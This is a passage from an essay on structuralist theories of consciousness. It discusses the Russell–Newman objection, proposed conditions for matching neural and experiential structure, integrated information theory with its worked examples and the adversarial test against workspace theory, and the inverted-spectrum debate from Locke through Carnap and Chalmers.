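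Russell himself answered differently in a letter to Newman in April 1928, writing that he had not really meant that we know only the structure of the physical world. He said he had always assumed that perceptions and physical events belong to the same space and time, so that we know some of the relations directly. How much he conceded is open to dispute, since Landini (2017), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that a crucial "not" is missing from the letter.

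Lyre applies Russell's answer to the brain. The sense organs turn light, pressure and chemicals into nerve impulses, so the brain seems to have no access to what caused them. But the impulses preserve some relations in space and time. If something touches your arm in one place and then another, two different nerve fibres respond, one after the other. Lyre adds that the senses overlap. You can hear a deep bass note and feel it in your stomach, or see a black surface in the sun and feel that it is hot. He thinks these overlaps connect the whole system to the world, including the senses that respond to properties other than place and time.

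This is a plausible account of how brain states could represent the world, but it does not establish which relations between brain states matter for experience. "Louder than" is not itself a relation in space or time. Overlaps between the senses may help calibrate loudness, but it is less clear that they determine what loudness is.

### Tying relations to experience

Kleiner's solution is the condition he developed with Ludwig, which requires each relation to have a further aspect of experience that changes exactly when the relation breaks down. He reaches it by showing that weaker conditions fail. It is not enough for some experience to accompany the relation, because that experience could have nothing to do with it. Requiring the experience to involve the same number of things as the relation helps little, because "louder than" and "equally loud" both involve two tones, so the number doesn't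 distinguish them.

The relation "louder than" meets the full condition, as does relative similarity between colours. An arbitrary ordering (such as medium, quiet, loud) fails because no experience comes and goes with it.

Kleiner argues that a single relation cannot meet the condition if every rearrangement of its elements would disturb it, and he acknowledges this as a limit. The order of the three tones seems to be such a relation, and it would be odd to exclude such a clear case. However, his formal definition is more permissive than this summary suggests, because it covers changes from one pair to another, and "louder than" still holds after some of those. The condition therefore gives real content to claims about the structure of experience, but it does not show which relations in the brain correspond to that structure.

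### Why a mapping does not select a structure

Kleiner argues that even if researchers chose the relations properly and found a real match, the match would not explain or predict the structure of experience, or give us any control over it.

In an invented example, neurons in an auditory area fire 10 times a second for the quiet tone, 20 times for the medium one and 40 times for the loud one. The mapping pairs each firing rate with an experience and preserves their order. But researchers can check this only if they already know both orders. If they knew only the firing rates, they could make any pairing preserve structure by choosing a suitable order for the experiences, as we did with the key, the spoon and the coin.

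The pairings also leave open what would happen if the brain were different. If a disease made the neurons fire 25 times a second for every tone, the patient might stop hearing any difference in loudness, or she might hear the same differences as before because another area is responsible for them. The original match is compatible with both. Kleiner points out that most philosophical accounts of explanation require information about what would have happened if things had been different. On an older account, scientists explain something by deriving it from a general law and initial conditions. The match does not meet this standard either, because a mapping is not a general law.

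He compares the brain to a computer running a game. The code defines objects and their properties, and specifies how to draw them on the screen. It determines the layout of the scene without having to resemble it, and a programmer can work out how changing a line would change the scene. Similarly, the brain could determine the structure of experience without mirroring it. IIT, for instance, calculates a structure from a description of a physical system using a procedure that does not preserve structure in this sense.

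The objection is sound against the bare claim that a mapping exists, but a structuralist can make a stronger claim. She could propose a law that, for any person and any state of this auditory area, the loudness of tones follows the same order as the firing rates they evoke. This law predicts that the patient will hear all the tones as equally loud, and that a new tone evoking 30 impulses a second will sound louder than the medium one and quieter than the loud one. Unlike the three pairings, it specifies the relevant neural relation without reference to the person's experience, and it covers cases that nobody has measured. Chalmers's principle of structural coherence similarly implies that a visual system with only two axes would produce two-dimensional colour experience.

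Kleiner could reply that the law then provides the explanation, and that the right law may not preserve structure. He expects that researchers will have to build structural theories one by one, using different mathematics for different ideas. A match between tones and firing rates also holds equally in both directions, but we expect the brain to explain the experience and not the reverse. *How-tests for consciousness and direct neurophenomenal structuralism* therefore requires that the structure of experience be grounded in neural structure. This means that experience has its structure because of the brain's, which a mapping alone cannot establish.

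### How the brain uses a pattern

Paßler and Doerig think that a match must also affect what the brain does. Researchers learn about the structure of experience through reports, such as similarity ratings. If a neural structure mirrors experience but has no systematic influence on those ratings, the ratings cannot be evidence of the match. A useful candidate must therefore shape behaviour in a way that preserves its structure.

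This rules out the physical positions of neurons, because if a surgeon could move a neuron while keeping all its connections intact, later processing would be the same. That applies even in the early visual cortex, where neighbouring neurons often respond to neighbouring places in the visual field, and their layout seems a natural match with visual experience. Similarly, in Lyre's example of touch, the distance between two nerve fibres can matter only through its effects on what they connect to.

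Similar brain signals must have similar meanings, not just some influence on later processing. Paul Revere arranged for one lantern to mean that the British were coming by land and two that they were coming by sea. These signals made a difference, but their similarity meant nothing. If a brighter lantern had meant a larger army, similar signals would have had similar meanings. Paßler and Doerig look for this kind of organisation in the brain.

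Even an organised pattern may go unused. Here is an invented example with three neurons, each of which responds most strongly to one colour.

| Sample | Red neuron | Orange neuron | Blue neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Red** | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| **Orange** | 6 | 10 | 1 |
| **Blue** | 1 | 1 | 10 |

The straight-line distance between the red and orange patterns is about 5.7, and each is about 13.7 from blue. A researcher would conclude that the neurons represent red as more like orange than like blue. But suppose the next stage of processing registers only which neuron fires most. Each colour then produces a single signal, and all three signals are equally different from one another. The similarities the researcher measured have no effect on later processing. Paßler and Doerig note that other scientists have proposed a read-out of this kind for colour, so the good match in V4 does not guarantee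 that the brain uses the similarities measured there. People do give graded similarity ratings, so some part of the brain must preserve the relations, but it may not be the area that matches best.

Their last requirement concerns content. Colour and emotion can both vary along two axes: red–green and blue–yellow for colour, and pleasant–unpleasant and calm–aroused for emotion. A group of neurons involved in seeing and another involved in feeling could therefore have activity patterns with the same structure. Paßler and Doerig argue that the difference in content lies in what they call computational context, the processes that supply each group with signals and use its output. With suitable connections, the two groups could exchange roles. *Context-sensitive computational mechanistic explanation in cognitive neuroscience* makes a similar point about the functions of brain areas, using the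 example of a truck's pistons. They normally power the truck, but they slow it down when the driver engages the engine brake. Which function they perform depends on the ignition and the valves.

If Paßler and Doerig are right, localist theories cannot explain the content of an experience from activity in a sensory area alone. Copying the pattern into a global workspace would not help, because the copy would need a suitable context of its own. A localist could answer that context determines what a pattern represents for the rest of the brain, but not what it is like to have the experience. The argument from reports does not refute this, since it concerns which structures researchers can test. A structuralist might also doubt that the spaces for colour and emotion would still match in full detail. Colour space is lopsided, for example, because blues can look darker than yellows.

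### Correlation, constraint and explanation

In the tone example, the rise in firing rate with loudness is a correlation. Researchers who apply the structural similarity constraint would exclude brain areas that put the tones in the wrong order, which can narrow the search without explaining anything. An explanation needs something like the proposed law, together with evidence that the order of loudness depends on these firing rates. Experimenters could test this by stimulating the neurons and checking whether people's judgements change as the law predicts.

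A successful experiment would most directly explain the judgements. Researchers would need a premise like structural coherence to also explain how the tones sound. Even then, the hard problem would remain. McKilliam (2025), in *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science*, suggests that consciousness might still seem mysterious even after scientists have a theory of it, and distinguishes this from the difficulty of choosing between theories when our access to consciousness is limited.

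The dispute about context shows how hard that choice could be. If surgeons disconnected the auditory area from everything that uses its output, while its neurons kept firing exactly as before, a localist would expect the experience of loudness to continue. If context determines content, the experience should change or disappear. But the area could no longer influence what the patient said, so her reports could not show which theory was right.

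## Can a theory start from experience and work towards the physical?

Integrated information theory (IIT) is the most developed attempt to start from experience and work towards the physical. Tononi, who introduced it in 2004, reasoned from the essential features of experience to the physical systems that could have them. Most theories of consciousness begin instead with something the brain does, such as broadcasting information, and then have to explain why experience should go with it. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, describe IIT's approach as addressing the hard problem backwards.

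A correlation alone between brain activity and experience cannot predict the structure of an experience, but supporters of integrated information theory (IIT) hope to calculate that structure from a description of the physical system alone.

### From axioms to postulates

In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) start from the claim that experience exists. They argue that nobody can coherently doubt this, because doubting is itself an experience. They add five properties that they consider just as certain and true of every conceivable experience, and call all six claims axioms.

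Suppose someone wakes from dreamless sleep and sees a white wall, her bed and her body. The experience exists for her. It is specific, since the wall is white and not another colour. It is unified, because she doesn't see the left side of the room separately from the right. It is definite, because it includes the scene in front of her but not the wall behind her head. It has structure, since her body is on the bed and the bed is in the room.

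Each axiom has a physical counterpart, called a postulate. In IIT, "physical" refers only to what an observer can find out by manipulating things and watching what happens. Something exists physically if it can affect other things and be affected by them, which Albantakis and colleagues call having cause–effect power. The postulates are conditions on the substrate of an experience, which is the set of units (such as neurons) that the experience depends on.

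| Axiom | Every experience… | Its substrate must… |
|---|---|---|
| **Existence** | exists | have cause–effect power |
| **Intrinsicality** | exists for itself | have this power over itself |
| **Information** | is specific | pick out one particular cause and one particular effect |
| **Integration** | is a unified whole | do this as a whole, and not as a collection of separate parts |
| **Exclusion** | is definite | be one particular set of units, more integrated than any set that overlaps it |
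| **Composition** | has structure | contain groups of units with their own causes and effects, which can overlap |

Space, time and the sense of self are not on the list. Albantakis and colleagues think that we can conceive of experiences without them, and that people actually have such experiences in dreams, in meditation or on drugs.

Under the composition postulate, a system's cause–effect structure consists of all its "distinctions" and "relations". A group of units gives rise to a distinction if it has its own cause and effect within the system, which its parts could not have separately. A relation exists between distinctions whose causes or effects overlap.

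IIT's central claim is that an experience is identical to such a structure, not to the neurons or their activity at that moment. The form of the structure is what the experience is like, and the total integrated information in it, written Φ (phi), is the quantity of consciousness. Albantakis and colleagues stress that they mean identity, not a correspondence between two separate things, and that the structure should fully explain every feature of the experience.

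Φ depends heavily on how units are connected. Albantakis and colleagues simulated six units in a ring, each copying the one before it. Φ was only 7.65 because the groups of units had no causes and effects beyond those of their members. Six units in a more varied lattice had 24 distinctions, more than 600,000 relations and a Φ of 6,747.

### Integration in a system of two units

Suppose that two units, A and B, can each be on or off, and that each copies the other at every step. If A is on and B is off, then at the next step A will certainly be off and B will be on. Now suppose we cut both links and feed each unit a random signal instead. Each unit has a one in two chance of ending up in the same state as before, so the probability of the whole next state falls from 1 to 1/4. The loss is

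log₂(1 ÷ ¼) = 2 bits.

If each unit copies itself instead, A will stay on and B will stay off. The units aren't connected, so separating them leaves the probability at 1, and the loss is log₂(1 ÷ 1) = 0. According to IIT, no experience could belong to both units together, even if an observer finds it convenient to treat them as a single system.

This simplifies the full measure. In IIT 4.0, the logarithm is multiplied by the probability of the state, so unreliable links count for less. If each copy succeeded nine times in ten, the expected next state would have a probability of 0.81, and the loss would be 0.81 × log₂(0.81 ÷ 0.25), or about 1.4. A full calculation also measures how far the present state depends on the previous one, and takes the smaller of the two results. It must check every way of dividing the system, including one-way cuts, to find the weakest point.

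The exclusion postulate then requires comparing overlapping sets of units. In one example with three units, the integrated information is 0.17 for one pair, 0.13 for all three units and 0.06 for one unit alone. Only the pair qualifies as a substrate of consciousness, although all three units interact.

These calculations quickly become impossible. With eight units, there are 255 groups to check and up to about 6 × 10<sup>76</sup> relations. Albantakis and colleagues accept that nobody can carry out the full procedure for a realistic system. Barrett and colleagues argue that Φ is not even well defined for real physical systems. They also point out that fundamental physics describes continuous fields, whereas IIT assumes separate units, so IIT would have to change to fit that physics.

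### Why space feels extended

Neuroscientists can explain how the brain turns the eyes towards a bright dot. *Of maps and grids* accepts that such an explanation can fully account for the function, but objects that it leaves out the experience of the dot at a particular place in an extended visual field. This applies the distinction between the easy problems and the hard one to space.

Haun and Tononi (2019), in *Why Does Space Feel the Way it Does?*, chose space as IIT's first test case because we can partly take the experience of it apart. Blue just seems blue, with no obvious inner structure. But someone looking at the night sky can pick out a spot anywhere, as small as a star or as large as the whole sky. According to Haun and Tononi, the sky feels extended because of the way these spots are related:

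- **Connection:** every spot partly overlaps others, and the area where two spots overlap is also a spot.
- **Fusion:** two overlapping spots together make up a larger spot.
- **Inclusion:** every spot contains smaller spots or lies within larger ones.

Every spot also overlaps itself. Haun and Tononi use these relations to define other features of experienced space. They define a spot's location by the larger spots that contain it, much as a postal address places a house in a street and a town. They define the distance between two spots as the smallest spot that contains both.

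Haun and Tononi then simulated a row of eight units, A to H, all of them off, with each unit linked to itself and its immediate neighbours. Of the 255 possible groups of units, 133 gave rise to distinctions, and 117 of these had the full set of relations that spots have. The distinctions CDE and DEF, for example, overlap in DE and fuse into CDEF. When they scrambled the links, the network had more distinctions (153), but none had the full set.

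Barrett and colleagues describe a simpler version that makes the reason clear. Splitting a group of neighbouring units in two always cuts a link between them, so the group has causes and effects as a whole. Units C and F have no direct link, so separating them loses nothing, and they do not form a distinction together. The groups that do form distinctions are unbroken stretches of the row, which overlap and contain one another as stretches of a line do.

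The simulation is therefore only a modest test of whether IIT can recover an independently described structure. Haun and Tononi wrote the description of space themselves and picked a grid because parts of the visual cortex are organised like one. However, their description resembles mereology, an established formal theory of parts and wholes, and the scrambled network shows that their method does not find spatial structure everywhere. A harder test would use a structure that other researchers have measured, such as people's similarity ratings of colours. Kleiner regards the work on space as a first step in this direction and calls linking IIT to existing spaces of this kind "a next-level challenge".

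Introspection also limits how closely anyone can check the match. When we attend to part of the sky, we pick out many distinctions at once, and Haun and Tononi acknowledge that they infer the match between individual spots and individual distinctions.

Haun and Tononi's account makes surprising predictions about the brain. Neurons in the visual cortex have sideways links to their neighbours, and neuroscientists usually give these links a supporting role, such as adjusting the signals that arrive from the eyes. Haun and Tononi predict that disabling the links would make the experience of space disappear, even if the neurons went on firing as before. They also expect stronger links to make experienced space contract. This idea motivated the training experiment that Fleming and Shea cite, in which points at untrained positions came to seem closer together.

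Haun and Tononi also draw on cases of brain damage. People who lose the visual cortex on one side typically do not see darkness in the opposite half of their visual field, and may not notice that anything is missing. This fits IIT, but it also fits any other theory in which the experience of space depends on the visual cortex.

### Why time seems to flow

Comolatti, Grasso and Tononi (2024), in *Why does time feel the way it does?*, apply the same method to time. Like Husserl, they think the experienced present has some duration, estimated at between a few hundred milliseconds and three seconds. In their example, the present can include the first four notes of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony.

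Comolatti and colleagues call the parts of this present "moments". A moment might be one note, a pause, or several notes together. Moments overlap, fuse and contain one another as spots do, but they also have a direction. Each seems to slip away from now towards the past, and when two moments partly overlap, one always comes before the other.

To model this, Comolatti and colleagues use a grid whose links are stronger in one direction. Each of its seven units has a link of strength 0.6 to one neighbour, 0.1 to the other and 0.3 to itself. A group of units therefore mainly affects units on one side and responds to units on the other. This gives the cause–effect structure a direction, which Comolatti and colleagues identify with the felt direction of time.

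Varela linked the duration of the present to the time groups of neurons need to synchronise. Comolatti and colleagues argue that "time is a structure, not a process". On their account, a grid in a single state already has the whole structure, so the system does not have to go through any process for time to seem to flow.

This is a somewhat better test than the one for space, because William James and Husserl had described the extended present long before IIT existed. Comolatti and colleagues mainly try to recover what Husserl wrote about the immediate past. But the four relations are their own analysis, and it is only a conjecture that such grids are the basis of experienced time in the brain. Barrett and colleagues still consider the accounts of space and time a notable achievement, because no other major theory of consciousness has such accounts.

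### Doubts about the axioms

In 2018, the philosopher Tim Bayne questioned whether IIT's axioms can support a theory. He argued that some of them are not self-evident and that others are too thin to constrain a theory much.

Integration illustrates the second problem. Albantakis and colleagues argue that if we try to conceive of an experience that isn't unified, we conceive of two experiences instead, each unified. That may be right, but a critic could say it only reflects how we count experiences. In that case, the axiom would tell us little about what the brain has to be like.

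Exclusion is a better example of the first problem. It is hard to tell by introspection exactly where one's visual field ends, or whether a faint background hum is part of one's experience. Barrett and colleagues, who are broadly sympathetic to IIT, concede that exclusion is not obvious from introspection and treat it as a reasonable assumption.

Even if the axioms are true, the postulates do not follow logically from them. A film looks continuous although it consists of separate frames, and an experience might similarly be unified without a unified physical basis. The exclusion postulate requires the further principle that only the most integrated of several overlapping systems exists as an entity in its own right. The definiteness of experience does not seem to require this principle.

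Albantakis and colleagues reply that the postulates were never meant as deductions. They call the step from axioms to postulates an "inference to a good explanation", to be judged by how simple, precise and testable the resulting theory is. This defence is reasonable, but it means that the postulates are hypotheses like those of any other theory and lack the certainty of the axioms.

Albantakis and colleagues also claim that the postulates are sufficient for consciousness, because experience has no further essential properties. This claim is harder to defend, because consciousness might depend on some physical condition that does not affect how experience feels. Even a perfect list of felt features would not include that condition.

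### The Rosetta Stone problem

Chalmers has argued that IIT needs something like the Rosetta Stone, which helped scholars decipher hieroglyphs because it carries the same decree in Greek and in two Egyptian scripts. Suppose a scientist could calculate the cause–effect structure of someone's entire brain. She would have a vast list of distinctions and relations with a number for each, but she would still need to work out which part was the experience of blue and which was a toothache. The claim that experiences are identical to such structures implies that a translation exists, but it does not provide one.

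The accounts of space and time are attempts at the first entries in this dictionary. Haun and Tononi could propose a translation for space because introspection reveals parts and relations to look for in the mathematics. Blue would be much harder to translate because it seems to have no parts. They assume that colour has a structure too, and suggest that small, tightly linked clusters of units at each point of a grid might account for it, but they have not worked this out.

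Even the translation for space can be questioned, because stretches of the musical scale also overlap, join up and contain one another, but pitches do not feel spread out like the sky. Haun and Tononi could answer that we never hear a whole range of pitches side by side, as we see all of the sky at once.

Relations between experiences may offer another approach. Albantakis and colleagues expect similar experiences to have similar cause–effect structures. Researchers could then try to align the structures with people's similarity ratings without deciding beforehand which structure goes with which colour. Kawakita and colleagues aligned the ratings of different groups in this way. Researchers cannot yet do the same with cause–effect structures because nobody can calculate them for a real visual cortex.

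### The unfolding argument

According to IIT, two systems can behave identically and still differ in whether they are conscious. Albantakis and colleagues describe three possible coin counters for a tollbooth that opens its gate after eight coins. Each counter has three units, cycles through eight states and responds to coins in the same way as the others. But the first has a Φ of 21.01 and the second only 3.64. The third is not a single system, because one of its units affects the other two without being affected by them.

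The extreme case is a feed-forward network, in which signals travel in only one direction. Later units cannot affect earlier ones, so the network as a whole has no integrated information and cannot be conscious. Yet for any system of discrete units with loops, such as a simulated brain, some feed-forward network produces the same outputs from the same inputs. Roughly speaking, we can "unfold" a loop by replacing each trip round it with another layer of units.

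Doerig, Schurger, Hess and Herzog turned this into an objection to IIT in *The unfolding argument* (2019). Scientists study consciousness through what people say and do. If a system with loops reports seeing red, its unfolded twin will give the same report. IIT implies that only the first can be conscious, but no experiment based on reports or other behaviour could confirm this. They concluded that IIT and similar theories are either false or beyond the reach of science.

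Supporters of IIT accept that the two systems would behave alike, but answer that we should first test the theory on ourselves. We know that we are conscious, and we have good reason to trust healthy adults' reports. Albantakis and colleagues think that if IIT correctly predicted when people lose consciousness and how their experiences differ, we could extend it to systems whose reports we have no independent reason to trust. Physicists similarly apply laws tested on Earth to the interiors of stars.

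This reply shows that IIT can make testable claims about humans. It works less well for the unfolded twin. A theory on which consciousness depends only on function might fit all the human evidence equally well but imply that the twin is conscious. Scientists would then have to choose between the theories on other grounds, such as simplicity. The same problem arises for what IIT implies about digital computers.

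### The adversarial test

Much of the evidence that researchers cite for IIT comes from brain stimulation. Experimenters apply a magnetic pulse to the head and record the brain's electrical response. In awake people, the response spreads widely and varies from place to place. In deep sleep and under anaesthesia, it is more uniform and stays near the site of the pulse. Doctors have used a measure based on this difference to assess patients with brain injuries. Albantakis and colleagues describe the measure as a crude approximation of Φ. Barrett and colleagues disagree. They regard it as a proxy inspired by IIT that also fits weaker versions of the theory and perhaps global workspace theory.

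In an adversarial collaboration, supporters of rival theories agree beforehand on an experiment and on which results would count against each theory. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports one between supporters of IIT and supporters of the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene's version of workspace theory. Teams committed to neither theory collected and analysed the data. Of the 256 participants, 120 had fMRI scans and 102 had magnetoencephalography. The other 34 were people with epilepsy who had electrodes inside their skulls for medical reasons.

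Participants saw faces, objects, letters and made-up letter-like symbols, in three orientations, for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They watched for particular targets, such as a certain face and a certain object. This let the researchers examine how the brain responded to pictures that people saw clearly but did not have to act on.

| | Prediction of IIT | Prediction of workspace theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
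| **Where is the content?** | Mainly at the back of the cortex | Also in the prefrontal cortex | Both areas distinguished faces from objects, but evidence of orientation was largely confined to the back |
| **What happens while a picture stays in view?** | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture | The prefrontal cortex responds when the picture appears and when it disappears | Some activity at the back lasted, and the prefrontal cortex responded only when the picture appeared |
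| **Which areas synchronise?** | Areas at the back, for as long as the picture lasts | The prefrontal cortex and visual areas, briefly | The planned analysis supported neither prediction |

Using recordings from electrodes in the brain, the researchers could tell faces from objects more than 95 per cent of the time with data from areas at the back, and about 70 per cent of the time with data from the prefrontal cortex. As supporters of IIT had expected, adding the prefrontal data to the data from the back did not improve the results. At the back, 25 of 657 electrodes recorded activity that lasted as long as the picture was shown. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pair of responses.

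The missing synchrony was the most direct challenge to IIT. The electrodes picked up some synchrony at the back of the cortex, but it lasted less than three quarters of a second and occurred at lower frequencies than IIT predicted. Only 12 electrodes were in the earliest visual areas, so the researchers might have missed synchrony that was there. Information about a face's orientation also faded after about half a second, while the face was still in view. An exploratory analysis with a different measure found brief links between the prefrontal cortex and visual areas, which fits workspace theory.

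Ferrante and colleagues did not declare either theory the winner. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* interprets the results as showing that neither theory's central prediction fully held up, and concludes that measurement is a bigger problem than the vagueness of the theories. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes further planned experiments on non-human primates and mice.

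The collaboration tested proposals about which brain areas matter and when, not the axioms or the identity claim. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematical core of either theory is difficult to test directly, and that supporters could respond to bad results by revising their claims about the brain. After the first results came out in 2023, 124 researchers signed an open letter that called IIT pseudoscience, partly because they thought the experiments had not tested its core ideas. Critics and supporters continued the argument in journals in 2025. The critics are right that the core remains untested, but "pseudoscience" seems the wrong word, because IIT's supporters agreed in advance on predictions that could fail, and one of the most important ones did fail.

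### Does IIT answer the hard problem?

Supporters of IIT take the existence of experience as their first axiom and do not try to explain why it exists. In this respect they set the hard problem aside, as Chalmers did when he proposed treating experience as basic. *IIT's Scientific Counter-Revolution* quotes a 2008 passage on the same idea. According to this passage, if consciousness is a fundamental property, we could picture the universe as mostly dark, with human beings as some of its brightest objects and the stars as mere dust.

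But IIT is also more ambitious than Chalmers's programme. Chalmers wanted laws that connect physical processes with experience. Supporters of IIT claim that an experience and its cause–effect structure are the same thing, which would leave no connection to explain. Haun and Tononi write about bridging the explanatory gap, and *Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity* presents the work on space as explaining why spatial experiences feel the way they do.

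Levine's objection to identifying pain with C-fibre firing seems to apply here as well. Someone could understand the cause–effect structure of a grid in every detail and still wonder why it feels extended, or why it feels like anything. Albantakis and colleagues would say that this objection starts from the structure when it should start from experience. In their view, experience is what exists in its own right, and a cause–effect structure describes it in terms of what an observer can manipulate and measure, so there is no question of how the structure produces the experience. This position is coherent, but it removes the question only for someone who already accepts that the experience and the structure are identical. So far, the detailed support for that identity comes from simulations of very small networks.

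Barrett and colleagues distinguish this "strong" IIT from a "weak" version. Supporters of weak IIT look for measurable brain properties that help explain features of experience, without claiming that experience is identical to any of them. Weak IIT sets the hard problem aside, much as Seth's work on the "real problem" does. It can account for the brain-stimulation results, but it gives no general rule for working out from a system's physical properties whether it has experience and what that experience is like.

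## Does structure capture what an experience is like?

Supporters of IIT claim that an experience is identical to a structure, and some other structuralists hold that a colour is just its place among the other colours. The best-known objection to such claims is the inverted spectrum. In 1690, the philosopher John Locke imagined that a violet might look to one man the way a marigold looks to another, and that neither could ever find out.

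Suppose that Anna and Ben both call tomatoes red and grass green, and agree about which colours look alike. But tomatoes give Ben the experience that grass gives Anna, and grass gives him the one that tomatoes give her. His other colour experiences also differ from hers, in a way that preserves all the similarities between colours. Ben learned the word "red" from tomatoes and fire engines, so he uses it as Anna does. If this is possible, two people's colour experiences can have exactly the same structure and still differ in what they are like.

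The argument works only if colours can be exchanged in a way that leaves every relation among them unchanged. Mathematicians call such a rearrangement a symmetry, or automorphism, and we can work out which symmetries any structure has.

### Exchanging four hues

Suppose red, yellow, green and blue are evenly spaced around a ring in that order, with neighbours differing by 5 and the two opposite pairs (red–green and yellow–blue) differing by 7. If red and green change places, each still differs from yellow and blue by 5, and they still differ from each other by 7, so no rating of differences would reveal the exchange.

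Red can move to any of the four places. Green must then go to the opposite place, because the two have to stay 7 apart. Yellow can take either of the remaining places, and blue takes the last one. That makes 4 × 2 = 8 symmetries. One moves nothing, and the other seven are as follows.

| Rearrangement | Red becomes | Yellow becomes | Green becomes | Blue becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange red and green | Green | Yellow | Red | Blue |
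| Exchange yellow and blue | Red | Blue | Green | Yellow |
| Make both exchanges | Green | Blue | Red | Yellow |
| Move every hue one place round | Yellow | Green | Blue | Red |
| Move every hue one place back | Blue | Red | Yellow | Green |
| Exchange red with yellow and green with blue | Yellow | Red | Blue | Green |
| Exchange red with blue and yellow with green | Blue | Green | Yellow | Red |

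In the earlier four-hue table, no two ratings are equal, so a symmetry must keep every pair in place. Red is the only hue in both the red–yellow pair and the red–green pair, so red must also stay in place. The same reasoning applies to the other three hues, so the only symmetry is the one that moves nothing.

If Anna gave these ratings and Ben's experiences of red and green were swapped relative to hers, a careful experimenter could detect the swap. Anna would rate a red and a yellow sample as 5 apart, and Ben would rate them as 4 apart.

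### Is colour space even enough?

Kleiner points out that the usual thought experiment assumes a fairly even colour space. He regards LAB as the closest approximation we have to the space of experienced colours, and LAB is very uneven. Yellow is most vivid when light, and blue when dark. A dark yellow looks brown or olive, while a dark blue still looks blue. If Ben's yellow and blue were swapped, navy and sky blue would look like different kinds of colour to him, but not to Anna. Colours can also seem pleasant or unpleasant, and Kleiner thinks that including such features might remove any remaining symmetries.

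The 93-colour study supports him to some extent. If the colours had been close to symmetrical, aligning two groups' ratings without labels should sometimes have produced an inverted pairing, with the reds matched to the greens. Instead, the alignments between groups with typical vision were nearly right. But the asymmetry may partly reflect which 93 colours the researchers chose, since an uneven sample from a perfectly symmetrical space would also be asymmetrical.

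Physicists distinguish exact symmetries from approximate ones, and *Collapse and Measures of Consciousness* (2020) applies the distinction to experience. Up and down quarks are similar enough that exchanging them has little effect on some calculations, but the symmetry is only approximate. Exchanging positive and negative charges comes closer, but the symmetry becomes exact only if we also mirror space and reverse time. The paper compares these cases with an exchange of blue and green experiences, and finds little support for a symmetry in either introspection or what we know about the brain. It considers the case for a symmetry between pain and pleasure even weaker.

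An approximate symmetry might be enough for the everyday version of the story, because Ben's differences from Anna could be so small that they never came up in conversation. But they would still be differences in structure, so his case would not show that quality can vary while structure stays the same.

### Why uneven colours do not settle the matter

A defender of the inverted spectrum can make the argument even if human colours are not symmetrical, by imagining a creature that sees only four evenly spaced hues, each of which looks different from the others. Red and green have the same relations to everything else in this creature's experience, so any difference between what they are like can't consist in those relations.

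A structuralist might compare the hues to the corners of a square. The square has four distinct corners, but nothing about its shape singles one out. The creature could likewise tell its hues apart when it saw them together, but there would be no further fact about which of them was red. This view is consistent but hard to accept. On Kleiner's definition, accepting it also means giving up structuralism for this creature, because the relations no longer identify each hue.

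A different kind of inversion does not require symmetry. Suppose Ben's four colour experiences are unlike any Anna has had, but the differences between them exactly match those in her uneven table. His experiences are not a rearrangement of hers, so the absence of symmetries in her colour space does not rule out this case. Chalmers's example of sounds spread over a two-dimensional field works the same way.

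Kleiner's test therefore doesn't establish that a quality is nothing but its position. Without symmetries, we can identify each quality by its position, but we can also identify people by their fingerprints, and people don't consist of fingerprints. To conclude that red is nothing but its position, a structuralist has to argue that no other quality could occupy the same position in a structure of the same form. Measurements of colour space can't show this, because they only record the positions.

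### From Carnap's similarities to Chalmers's coordinates

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried to describe experience through relations alone in *The Logical Structure of the World* (1928), usually known as the *Aufbau*. He began with whole momentary experiences and a relation of similarity between them. He thought that science could be objective only if it dealt with structure, since people cannot compare the contents of their experiences directly. *Experience and Structure* (2002) traces the current debate about consciousness to this contrast between private content and public structure, which Chalmers and others took from Carnap and the philosopher C. I. Lewis.

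Carnap wanted to construct colours out of similarities, so he could not assume that experiences contain colours. Roughly speaking, he collected experiences into the largest possible groups in which every member is similar to every other, and treated each group as a quality. Red would be the group of all experiences with red in them.

Nelson Goodman, whose criterion for identical qualities Clark later used, found two ways this can fail. In the first, there are three experiences, each of two coloured patches: red and green, green and blue, and blue and red. Any two share a colour, so Carnap's method puts all three in one group. But no colour appears in all three, and the group does not correspond to any quality. Goodman called this the difficulty of imperfect community.

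The companionship difficulty arises when one quality never occurs without another. If someone sees red only together with green, but sometimes sees green alone, then the group of experiences containing red falls entirely within the larger group containing green. The method picks out only the largest groups, so it identifies green but not red.

Chalmers takes Goodman's basic worry to be that a single relation of similarity is not rich enough to recover everything about what experiences are like. He thinks a structuralist could respond in several ways, such as using separate relations for similarity in red–green respects, yellow–blue respects and brightness, and letting similarity come in degrees. These changes help when there are many experiences to compare. But if all we know about a creature is that it has two experiences that differ in every respect, we still know hardly anything about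 either.

Chalmers prefers to give each colour three coordinates between −1 and 1, but this raises the problem of how to describe the axes. If we specify that they measure redness, blueness and brightness, the description seems complete, but "redness" isn't a structural notion. If we say only that they are colour axes, we can't tell some colours apart. For example, (1, 0, 1) is a bright, pure red if the redness axis comes first, and a bright, pure blue if the blueness axis comes first. If we say only that they are dimensions of experience, the coordinates might not describe colours at all.

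We can count the rearrangements of colours that this model leaves open. The possible colours fill a cube. We can order its three axes in six ways and reverse each axis or leave it as it is, so the cube has 6 × 2³ = 48 symmetries. Specifying which axis is brightness, and which end of it is bright, reduces these to eight. These correspond to the eight rearrangements of the evenly spaced hues, because red and green lie at opposite ends of one colour axis and yellow and blue at opposite ends of the other. A structuralist could reduce the number further by adding the unevenness of real colours to the model.

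Chalmers thinks the most consistent structuralist would say only that the axes are dimensions of experience, and deny that this leaves anything out. Carnap would probably also have denied that his structure left anything out, because he regarded hypotheses such as an undetectable inversion as meaningless.

### The case for ontic structuralism

Ontic structuralism, also called metaphysical structuralism, is the view that structure is all there is to consciousness. Negro (2025) argues against it in *Three arguments against metaphysical structuralism in consciousness research*.

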